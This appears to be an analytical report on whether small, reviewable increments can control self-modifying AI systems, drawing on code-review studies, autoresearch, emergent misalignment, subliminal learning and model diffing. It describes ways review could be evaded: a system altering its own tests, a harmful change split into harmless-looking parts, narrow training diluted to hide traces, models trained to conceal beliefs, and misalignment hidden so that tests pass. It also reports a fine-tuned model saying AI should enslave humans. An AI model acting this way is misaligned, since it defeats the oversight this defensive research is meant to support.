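# Small reviewable increments as a control on how fast self-modifying systems can change

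## What self-modifying systems change, and the case for small steps

A self-modifying system is an AI system whose outputs include lasting changes to its own code, instructions, memory, weights or training process. Researchers have built simple ones for decades. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but it relied on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules, according to Ren, Chen and colleagues in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Language models have made self-modification far more common, because a model that can write code and plain English can also rewrite the code and instructions that guide its own behaviour. Leading laboratories now say that models able to improve autonomously are near, the Associated Press reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

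One proposal for controlling self-modifying systems is to adapt a practice from software engineering and let them change only in small steps, each of which a reviewer can inspect and refuse. The hope is that a system limited to small steps cannot become dangerous before anyone notices. Whether this works depends on what the system changes and on who, or what, reviews the changes.

### What the system can change

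The definition covers only lasting changes. Ren and colleagues divide an agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it act, into two parts. These are the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds, and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Anything else, such as the text of a task in progress, is temporary, and the agent usually discards it when the task ends. Schmid makes the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. An agent that edits a program and reruns a failed test has improved its output but starts the next task unchanged, while an agent that records a new skill has changed what will run next time.

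The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, is the easiest part to change. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens when a tool fails. Schmid reports one case in which an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing on harness edits. The edits raised the number of tasks the model Kimi K3 solved from 69 to 79 out of 89, partly through better retries and loop detection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own Python code, improved from 20% to 50% on a benchmark of real software faults, according to AlphaSignal's *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves*.

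Instructions, memories and stored skills are mostly text. Ren and colleagues use "skill" to mean a named change to the agent that the agent keeps and reuses, such as a written procedure or a small tool with directions for calling it. Writing a skill can take seconds, and it then affects every later task in which the agent retrieves it.

Changing the weights takes longer and costs more than changing the scaffold. The agent normally produces experience, such as scored attempts at tasks, and a separate training procedure adjusts the weights to fit it. Ren and colleagues note that these updates alter the model's behaviour globally, whereas scaffold changes are faster and easier to reverse.

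A system can also change the pipeline that trains its successor. Schmid reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which mutates programs and keeps those that score best, sped up a piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. According to 虎嗅网's essay *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped monitor and debug the model's own training. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code at 80% in May 2026.

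Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The question matters for the training pipeline because the model that writes the pipeline's code and the model it trains are different systems. The classification in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) covers models, memory, tools and workflows, but not the pipeline. This report includes the pipeline because changes to it last and the next model inherits them.

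### Diffs, increments and review gates

Programmers rarely reread a whole program to find out what a colleague has changed. They read a diff, a record of exactly what differs between one version and the next:

```
- warmup_iters = 200
+ warmup_iters = 240
```

The line with the plus sign replaces the line with the minus sign. The number sets how many training steps a model's learning rate takes to reach its maximum. An AI agent made this edit in one of the experiments that He, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Beneath the Diff* (2026).

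Reviewers compare a proposed change against another version of the program, called the reference version. The size of the diff depends on which version they choose. For example, a program may differ by one line from yesterday's version and by ten thousand from last year's.

An increment is one proposed change that a reviewer accepts or rejects as a whole. Programmers usually call it a pull request, or at Google a changelist. Harold, in *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*, asks for increments that each do exactly one thing. A reviewer could easily miss one reversed condition in a change spread over 40 files, but would be much more likely to catch it if only that condition and its test had changed. Under *Small CLs*, Google's public guidance for its programmers, 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 is usually too large, and reviewers may reject a change for its size alone.

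Some self-modifying systems have a built-in limit on the size of each revision. *DUET* (2026) describes a pair of agents, one that solves problems and one that grades solutions, which are revised in turn. In a prompt, each unbroken block of changed text counts as one edit. The allowance falls from four edits per revision to two as the updates go on. A revision within the allowance is accepted. One that exceeds it gets a second attempt, and if that still contains more than twice the allowance, the loop discards it and keeps the old text. The maximum is therefore eight edits at the start and four at the end. An agent's first revision is exempt, because an agent that starts with an empty prompt needs a complete one.

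The review gate is the person, program or test that must accept an increment before it takes effect. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) treats this as admission control, in which the agent proposes changes to its own behaviour and an external program decides which ones persist. Another model can also be part of the gate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sketches a nightly repair system in which one agent writes each fix, automated tests check it, and a second agent reviews whatever passes.

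Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a change has taken effect. Teams that store every accepted version, as most do with the program Git, can restore old code with a single command. But *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) cautions that rollback covers only the effects within its recovery model. For example, restoring old code does not recall messages that the newer code has already sent.

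### A worked example: autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published a small program called *autoresearch*. It lets an AI agent experiment overnight with training a small language model on one graphics processor. Karpathy (2026) lists three files that matter. Nobody changes prepare.py, which holds the data preparation and evaluation. The agent freely edits train.py, which contains the model and its training procedure in about 630 lines. The human edits program.md, which holds the agent's instructions in prose.

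The agent first runs the unmodified train.py to get a baseline score. The score is validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on, so lower is better. The agent then edits train.py, saves the edit in Git and trains for five minutes. In a series of 83 experiments that Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces, the agent kept 15 edits, each of which improved the score. The first halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, which allowed more adjustments in the same five minutes. The edited file became the new reference version. If the score had got worse, the agent would have gone back to the last good version and tried something else.

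He and colleagues write the acceptance rule for loops of this kind in a form equivalent to the following. Keep the edit $\rho$ if

$$m(P_t \oplus \rho) - m(P_t) > \varepsilon$$

where $P_t$ is the current training program, $P_t \oplus \rho$ is the same program with the edit applied, $m$ is the score (with its sign arranged so that higher is better) and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for random noise. The comparison runs against the latest accepted version, never against the program with which the night began. The list of kept edits has a small example of what follows from that. Some parts of the model can look back over only a short window of earlier text. The agent cut this window from a half of the full context to a quarter, and in a later edit from a quarter to an eighth. Each edit halved the window, and between them they left it at a quarter of its original length.

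The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. In one two-day run, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Kahn reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) that the same 20 made a larger model 11% faster to train. According to Schmid, the time needed to match the quality of the older model GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The only check on each edit is the score from a five-minute training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* credits the pattern's success to this single number, which either fell or did not. In the version of the instructions that *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reprints, the agent reads the result and keeps or reverts the edit itself. A person writes program.md in the evening and finds a log of experiments in the morning. Karpathy confined the agent to one file partly to keep the "diffs reviewable", but edits take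 effect and the loop continues whether or not anyone reviews them.

The evaluation needs no reviewer as long as it doesn't change. The task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which apply autoresearch, forbid the agent to touch the evaluation function, the time budget or the data files, or to install new software. These rules are in a prompt, so they depend on the agent obeying them. Other designs enforce the limits through access controls. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), where an agent edits the program around a coding model, the verifier and the model's settings are read-only. The agent must also predict what each edit will fix and what it might break, and whether the edit stays depends on the next round of tests.

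Autoresearch is an indirect form of self-modification because, as Kahn points out, the agent adjusts the training of a different and much smaller model. Karpathy expects the frontier laboratories to run the same kind of loop at scale, with agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges".

### The argument in six premises

The small-step proposal predates all of these systems. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, would adopt a change to itself only after proving that the change would help. Steunebrink (2017), an AI researcher who had worked with Schmidhuber on implementing that design, made the more modest proposal that self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The essay from 虎嗅网 calls for human approval of every major change to a self-improving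 system, whereas a strict small-step rule allows no major changes.

Capping the size of each increment and the number the gate accepts per day limits how far the system can move in a day. If something goes wrong, the cause should be one small diff, which a rollback can remove. This argument for small steps resembles mathematical induction. If the first version is acceptable, and each accepted step turns an acceptable version into another acceptable version, then every later version is acceptable too.

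The argument needs all six premises below to show that a system under this rule cannot turn harmful faster than its reviewers can stop it. If any one fails, small steps may still help, but they no longer guarantee that reviewers can stop the system in time.

1. A small diff makes a small change in behaviour. If altering one line can transform what the system does, then a limit on the size of diffs puts no limit on the size of the consequences.

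2. Small diffs are reviewed better. If reviewers miss as much in ten small diffs as in one large one, dividing the work has bought no extra scrutiny.

3. Reviewers can keep up. When increments arrive faster than anyone can examine them, the gate must either halt the work or let changes through unread, and a gate of the second sort controls nothing.

4. Acceptable steps add up to an acceptable total. If they do not, a run of individually reasonable approvals can end in a system that every reviewer would have refused as a whole, whether through drift, where nobody intended the result, or through splitting, where someone deliberately divided a harmful change into harmless-looking parts.

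5. The reviewer and the test stay fixed. If the system can alter them, because they lie outside the protected layer of parts that it may not change, then an increment can pass because the standard has moved.

6. Harm shows early enough to be undone. If a fault surfaces only after hundreds of later increments have come to depend on it, or after it has done damage outside the system, rollback arrives too late.

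Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension. For a given amount of change, halving the size of the increments doubles their number, so making each review easier (premise 2) may leave a team with too many reviews (premise 3). Autoresearch avoids this bottleneck by using a test as the review, but the case for small steps then depends far more on premise 5.

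## What counts as a small change

Premise 1 is that a small diff makes a small change in behaviour. A change can be small by three measures. The size of the diff is the amount of text, or the number of weights, that differs between two versions. The change in behaviour is how often, and how seriously, the two versions respond differently to the same inputs. The change in ability is how much better or worse the new version does at tasks, such as a set of maths problems.

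Google's guidance and DUET both limit how much text can change, because a program can count lines or edits before anything runs. Autoresearch accepts or rejects an edit on ability alone. None of the three covers broader behaviour, where a reviewer would expect most harm to appear.

A change can easily be large by one measure and small by another. Suppose a programmer renames the variable `lr` to `learning_rate` throughout a large program. The diff may run to thousands of lines, far too many under Google's guidance, but the program behaves exactly as before, as long as no other code looks the variable up by its old name.

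The opposite case happened at OpenAI while a team was training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. Human raters scored samples, and the training rewarded the model for high scores. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a refactor, a rewrite meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the training rewarded the text that people liked least. A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to natural language, so the output stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep at the time and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

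Both edits were refactors, so a gate can't safely wave changes through because of their label either.

### What a guarantee would take

For a limit on diffs to limit their consequences, there would have to be a fixed exchange rate between the two. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz bound. If $P$ is the current program and $P'$ the edited one, the bound is

$$d_{\text{behaviour}}(P, P') \le K \cdot d_{\text{text}}(P, P')$$

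where $d_{\text{text}}$ is the number of characters that differ, $d_{\text{behaviour}}$ is some measure of how differently the two programs act, and $K$ is a constant that holds for every edit. A reviewer who knew $K$ and capped edits at ten characters would know that behaviour could move by at most $10K$.

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, studied bounds of this form for changes to a program's input, with the code held fixed. Sorting has a bound with $K = 1$, because if every number in a list moves by at most 1, every entry in the sorted list also moves by at most 1. Finding the shortest route through a road network has a bound if the output is the route's length. If the output is the route itself, no $K$ exists, because a tiny change in one road's length can switch the answer to a completely different set of roads. Whether a bound exists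 therefore depends on what we measure. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) makes the same point about programs and machine-learning models, where a small change in the raw data may be irrelevant to the property that matters or decisive for it.

The most basic obstacle is the conditional branch, an instruction of the form "if this is true, do A, otherwise do B". A tiny change in the input can change whether the condition is true and send the program down the other path. Chaudhuri and colleagues show how to prove that the two paths agree near the point where the condition changes. Their method works for many standard algorithms, but they accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous.

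The effects of code edits are harder to bound than the effects of changes to input. The smallest edit is one character, and that can turn `>` into `<` in the condition that decides whether to delete a file. $K$ has to be at least as large as the worst change a one-character edit can cause. For an ordinary program, that is close to the worst thing the program could be made to do, so a bound that permits it after one edit doesn't help a reviewer.

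Numerical settings are a partial exception. A number in a settings file is an input to the code that reads it, so the 2012 results apply to it directly, and a small adjustment can have a provably small effect on a module that someone has analysed. The one-line edit to a model's warm-up steps is an adjustment of this kind, but a training run is a much larger program than the sorting and route-finding routines that Chaudhuri and colleagues cover in their proofs.

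### When the diff is millions of numbers

Weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A slight change to a language model's weights slightly shifts the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. But the model picks one word and continues from it, so even a slight shift can change which word it picks and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

A reviewer also can't read the diff of a model's weights. Engineers often adapt a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of numbers to add to them. A setting called the rank controls how many numbers are trained. For one model with about 7 billion weights, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) puts the count at about 2.5 million at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. A reviewer reading even the shorter list could not tell whether the model had learned to write French or to lie.

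Capping the number of trained parameters doesn't help much. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, for a model with 7.6 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Part of that gain may come from how the team ran the test, since an outside evaluation quoted in the paper puts the untrained model at 88%. Across six maths benchmarks, the average score was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% when training could change all the weights. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from the outside evaluation.

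The trained numbers probably brought out an ability that the model mostly had already, and Morris and colleagues suspect that the original training of this family of models included similar problems. A review gate still has to control what the system does next, wherever the ability came from. They also found that larger models need smaller updates to reach a given share of their best performance, so a fixed cap on update size would restrict larger models less.

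It is unclear whether a reviewer should measure this increment by its bytes or by the number of weights it changes. It is only 26 bytes, but each of its 13 numbers scales a fixed random pattern that the method adds to weight matrices throughout the model, so it slightly alters billions of weights.

Individual weights also differ greatly in importance. Earlier research had identified a few "super weights" on which some models depend. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set them to zero in OLMo-1B. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on a four-choice test fell from 61% to 27%, close to guessing. Zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. A reviewer therefore could not have picked out the critical weights by size alone.

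### Emergent misalignment: narrow training with broad effects

If a reviewer can't read the weights, they might instead read the training data and predict from it how the model will change. Two lines of research show that such predictions can be far off.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first in 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks designed to teach it to write insecure code. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) gives the main results. The original model rarely produced insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts,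 it suggested that AI should enslave humans. They called the effect emergent misalignment and found it in other models too, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

A reviewer who read those 6,000 examples would have correctly predicted that the model would write insecure code, but would have missed the more important change.

The effect does not depend on code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material, collecting eight answers to each of 168 questions outside those subjects. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

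Rates like these depend heavily on the questions and on who grades the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report that many studies use about fifty questions, and some fewer than ten. Their own benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They ran it on eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For each dataset they removed test items on the same subject, so a model trained on insecure code was not scored on writing malware. For 12 of the 13 they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers had caused it, not the fine-tuning or the test prompts alone. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed widely in which behaviours had changed.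 A gate that tracked only the overall rate could therefore pass a new version as unchanged even though one kind of misbehaviour had replaced another.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) offers the main counter-evidence. Its experiments did produce misalignment through narrow training, but the result was sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A handful of good examples at first appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect depended on differences in answer length. Once the researchers matched the lengths without changing the meaning, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This is good reason to distrust any single published rate, but it doesn't help premise 1, because a reviewer is unlikely to consider answer length a safety-relevant part of a diff.

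Some of the effect may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A gate might one day use such predictions to choose which questions to ask.

### Subliminal learning: harmless data that carries a trait

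With insecure code, a careful reader could at least have seen that something was wrong with the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues removed even that clue. Their work also appeared first in 2025 and then in *Nature*, in April 2026. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher produces data unrelated to the trait, such as sequences of numbers.
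3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers.
4. They ask the student questions about the trait, such as its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Training on code that the teacher had written had the same effect. When the teacher was misaligned, its students also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data.

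The transfer, which Cloud's team called subliminal learning, occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits also passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Self-modifying systems usually meet the same-model condition, because a system that trains on its own answers is both teacher and student. Its training data can therefore pass on a trait that a reviewer reading the data would not see.

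Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that standard auditing of the training data would not catch the signal. However, when they created the trait by adding a fixed push to the teacher's internal activity, the direction in which the resulting data would move the student's weights correlated with that push. This correlation could become a way to audit data by its effect on a model rather than by reading it.

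Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. In the open models they studied, it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of just an adapter. Much of the original evidence comes from models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. They could not inspect how that service does its fine-tuning, so their argument may not apply to those models.

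Their result on adapter size matters for a review gate even if they are right about the fragility. In a series of tests with a wolf-loving teacher, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of answers with a rank-2 adapter, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with about 9% for the untrained model. The trait increased and then decreased as more parameters were trained, so neither a small adapter nor a large one is reliably safer.

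The other concerns the conditions of the test. The 50% figure came from students trained and tested with the same system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, which told the model it was Qwen. When the researchers replaced it with one naming ChatGPT, the rate fell to 20%, and with no system prompt it fell to 13%. A gate that tested this student without a system prompt would have recorded a shift of about 4 percentage points, while people using it with its usual prompt would have seen a shift of about 41.

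### Model diffing: making weight changes readable

Model diffing is the attempt to produce something as useful for weights as a programmer's diff is for code. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that changes in weights are not generally interpretable, so most methods compare what the two models do internally or what they output. There is some reason to expect this to work. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the transmitted trait to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction from the teacher while it generated the data removed nearly all of the effect.

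Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activity at the first five tokens (words or parts of words) and averaged the difference between the two versions. They used one tool to translate this difference into words. They also amplified the difference and added it back into the model while it wrote, which pushed the output towards the subject of the training. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking produced text about baking, though the original passages had not been chosen for that subject.

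They tested this on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including cases of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. An AI agent that received these results, and could put five prompts to both versions of the model, identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. But the pass mark was low. For a misaligned model, the agent could pass by naming the subject, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for 30% of the models.

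The traces also fade under more realistic conditions. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer reached the pass mark on average. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left minimal traces or none, and laboratories do a great deal of broad training. Someone who wanted to hide a narrow change could also add unrelated text on purpose, though this would sometimes weaken the change's effect.

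*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works better than that of Minder and colleagues when training data is diluted with unrelated text. It did better at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts of unrelated text to one of training data. The method needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. On 1,000 passages of ordinary text, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions, then counts how often each token appears in those lists.

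Kocher and colleagues then tried diff mining on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, and then to conceal them. One belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. In an earlier contest with such a model, some human teams had failed to work out what was going on after tens of hours. A single pass of diff mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The results depended on which passages the researchers used. For example, a belief about colour words in Spanish answers surfaced when they used Spanish or multilingual text. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass before closer investigation.

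Other approaches reach broadly similar results. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) isolated the internal features responsible for new behaviour in ten narrowly fine-tuned models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the outputs of two model versions and describe the differences. This worked about as well as a more elaborate method that examines the models' internals. Goel and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes, but it is so far only a proof of concept.

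Model diffing can now reliably identify the subject of a narrow, undiluted round of training. It is much weaker on details, on broad training, and on behaviour that appears only in contexts the reviewer did not think to sample. A reviewer who sees the word "chocolate" on a list knows where to look, but not what the model will do or whether it matters.

### A definition for review gates

Premise 1 is false as a general claim about code or weights. A workable version of it has to define "small" by measured behaviour. An increment would count as small if, for every behaviour $b$ on a fixed list,

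$$|r_b(M') - r_b(M)| \le \eta_b$$

where $M$ is the reference version, $M'$ is the proposed one, $r_b$ is the rate at which a version shows the behaviour on a fixed set of inputs, and $\eta_b$ is the largest shift that the gate allows. EMERGE already supplies much of the procedure. Both versions answer the same questions, each behaviour has its own score, and the questions fall outside the subject of the change. It also measures ability separately, so that a model that has merely become less competent does not look malicious.

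The gate should limit changes in ability in both directions. Most gates check only for losses, but a control on how fast a system can change also needs to flag sudden gains like the one Morris and colleagues obtained from 26 bytes. Given what Nief and colleagues found, the tests should use the prompts and tools with which the system will actually run. The gate should also include model diffing to find behaviours missing from the list, since the formula covers only what someone thought to measure. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts.

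Some kinds of self-modification can meet this definition today. A tool can often check that mechanical edits such as renaming leave the new code equivalent to the old, so every shift is zero however long the diff is. A proof may be possible for a change to a numerical setting in a small, well-understood module. Changes to the harness usually need testing, but both versions can run on the same tasks within hours, and the model underneath stays the same.

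Instructions, memories and skills are a harder case. Unlike weights, they can be read by a reviewer, but their effect depends on which later tasks use them, and a test set may contain few of those tasks. Weight updates meet the definition only for the listed behaviours. That is a fair basis for accepting a narrow update whose training data came from people or an unrelated model, but a poor one for accepting broad training on the system's own output, where data review, model diffing and ready-made tests are all weakest.

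Changes to the training pipeline are the furthest from meeting this standard. The model whose behaviour matters doesn't exist when the reviewer reads the diff, so the gate has to train one before it can measure anything. A short trial run on a small model can catch a flipped sign like the one OpenAI's team missed, but it can't establish whether the same edit has the same effect on a model a thousand times larger.

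## Whether smaller changes get better reviews

Premise 2 is that reviewers check small diffs better than large ones. The most useful measure of a review is the share of a change's faults that the reviewer catches. Researchers rarely know this share for real software, because nobody has a complete list of the faults. Most studies therefore measure something easier, such as how many faults reviewers report or how long a change takes to pass review.

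### The Cisco study behind the 400-line rule

The best-known size limit, 200 to 400 lines, comes from a study that the software company SmartBear finished in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing product, before it went into the shared code. They did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, according to SmartBear's summary on CM Crossroads. They used a review tool that SmartBear sells, which recorded how many lines each review covered and how long it took.

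The full account is a chapter of SmartBear's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. Conley quotes and discusses it in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. A defect was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name could count as much as a security hole. Because the tool's own records of defects were not reliable enough, the SmartBear team picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the reviewers' discussions. They found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but found none in 61% of the reviews.

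SmartBear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit for a review and 400 the absolute maximum. It based this on a chart of defects found per 1,000 lines against the size of the review. Reviews of fewer than 200 lines often found defects at several times the average rate, and the rate dropped sharply above 200. Dividing the total lines by the number of reviews gives an average of 1,280 lines per review, although a few very large reviews may account for much of that.

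Defects found per line is the product of two quantities:

$$\frac{\text{defects found}}{\text{lines}} = \frac{\text{defects found}}{\text{defects present}} \times \frac{\text{defects present}}{\text{lines}}$$

SmartBear measured only the number of defects found per line, which is the share of defects that reviewers caught multiplied by the number of defects per line in the code. A drop in this number for changes above 200 lines could mean that reviewers missed a larger share of defects, or that large changes had fewer defects per line to begin with.

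Large changes often contain a lot of low-risk text. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, examined 100 unusually large pull requests from popular open-source projects. Only 31 were mainly new code. Another 25 were major refactorings such as moves and renames, 12 carried existing changes over to other versions of the program, and 8 updated outside software the program relied on. Lines changed in these other ways probably contain fewer new mistakes than freshly written ones.

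Measuring defects per 1,000 lines also exaggerates the pattern. One defect in a ten-line change counts as 100, while the same defect in a 500-line change counts as 2. Any small review that finds a defect will therefore appear high on the chart, however carefully the reviewer read the code.

The same ambiguity appears elsewhere in SmartBear's study. Reviews of changes that the author had annotated before review, about 15% of the total, found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made the reviewers less careful. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. Conley found the second more believable from experience. SmartBear thus took a low defect count as a sign of good code in annotated changes, although it took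 the same result as a sign of poor reviewing in large ones.

Review time might also explain the drop. According to the book, reviewers found defects at a constant rate per hour, whatever the size of the review. If they give a 1,000-line change little more time than a 200-line one, they will find fewer defects per line. Reviews of large changes would then be less thorough, but the remedy would be more time. Splitting a change would help only if reviewers spent more total time on the pieces than they would have on the whole.

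The study had no control group, covered one product at one company, and came from the firm that sold the tool. It is fair evidence that people report fewer problems per line when they review large changes, but it can't show that the size of a change makes them miss faults.

Many later summaries claim more than the study showed. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* says that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of defects. The Cisco counts can't support that figure, because they include only the defects that reviewers found. SmartBear also advertises a white paper with the claim that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines. Atlassian, another maker of programming tools, credits the study to Cisco and adds that most bugs turn up in the first 200 lines. Tekin's *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* treats the study as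 evidence about the bugs that teams ship, which the study did not measure, but concedes that the right limit may vary between teams.

### The same change, whole or in two parts

A better test gives different reviewers the same change, either whole or split into smaller parts. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) reports such a test with 28 participants: 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. Each participant first became familiar with a 3,000-line Java version of an arcade game by adding three small features to it.

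The participants then reviewed about 100 lines of changes spread over seven files. One part of the change programmed the behaviour of an enemy in the game. The other was a refactor that moved a method from all the enemy classes into the class they share. The researchers had planted three faults. Half of the participants received everything as one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each part. Each group had 14 people, so the maximum score was 42 detected faults per group.

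| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so even that result could be due to chance. Reviewers given the divided change did not find more real faults.

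The experiment had only 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The undivided change was also already small enough to be reasonable under Google's guidance. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dividing a 1,000-line change into ten.

In screen recordings, the participants with two pull requests looked up more of the surrounding code before they commented, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. One reviewer of the undivided change asked the author to fix a method in the mistaken belief that only one class used it.

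The most worrying result for a review gate is that the two groups together found just 37 of the 84 faults, or 44%. They read between 420 and 450 lines an hour, and both their speed and the size of the code were within SmartBear's limits. People who maintain a program every day might do better than people who have just learned it, but a small diff may still contain most of its faults after someone has read it.

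Other experiments have found more benefit in small changes. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Tao and Kim, in which students did better at review tasks, in about the same time, when the changes were separated by purpose. They also cite Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, who found in 2019 that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones.

### Evidence from large collections of pull requests

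Reviewers seem to lose attention as they work through a long list of files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which the 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file of a change than in the last. In the paper's own data, each extra file in a pull request cut the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%.

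It is less clear that small changes lead to fewer bugs later. Rahman and colleagues collected 330,343 pull requests, each changing at least two files, from 182 projects, and looked at the next pull request that changed each file. If it included a bug fix in that file, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. The rate of missed bugs was above 60% for pull requests of two or three files, 35% for ten files and above 59% for more than twenty. The researchers suggest that very small pull requests may give reviewers too little context.

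These figures are poor grounds for aiming at ten files. The bug label is rough, since any commit message containing a word such as "fix" or "error" counted, and 57% of the files got the label. A tiny pull request may also be a hasty repair to a troublesome file that would have needed another repair whoever reviewed it. The overall link between size and later bugs was very weak. Still, if the smallest changes were reliably the safest, a collection this large should have shown some sign of it.

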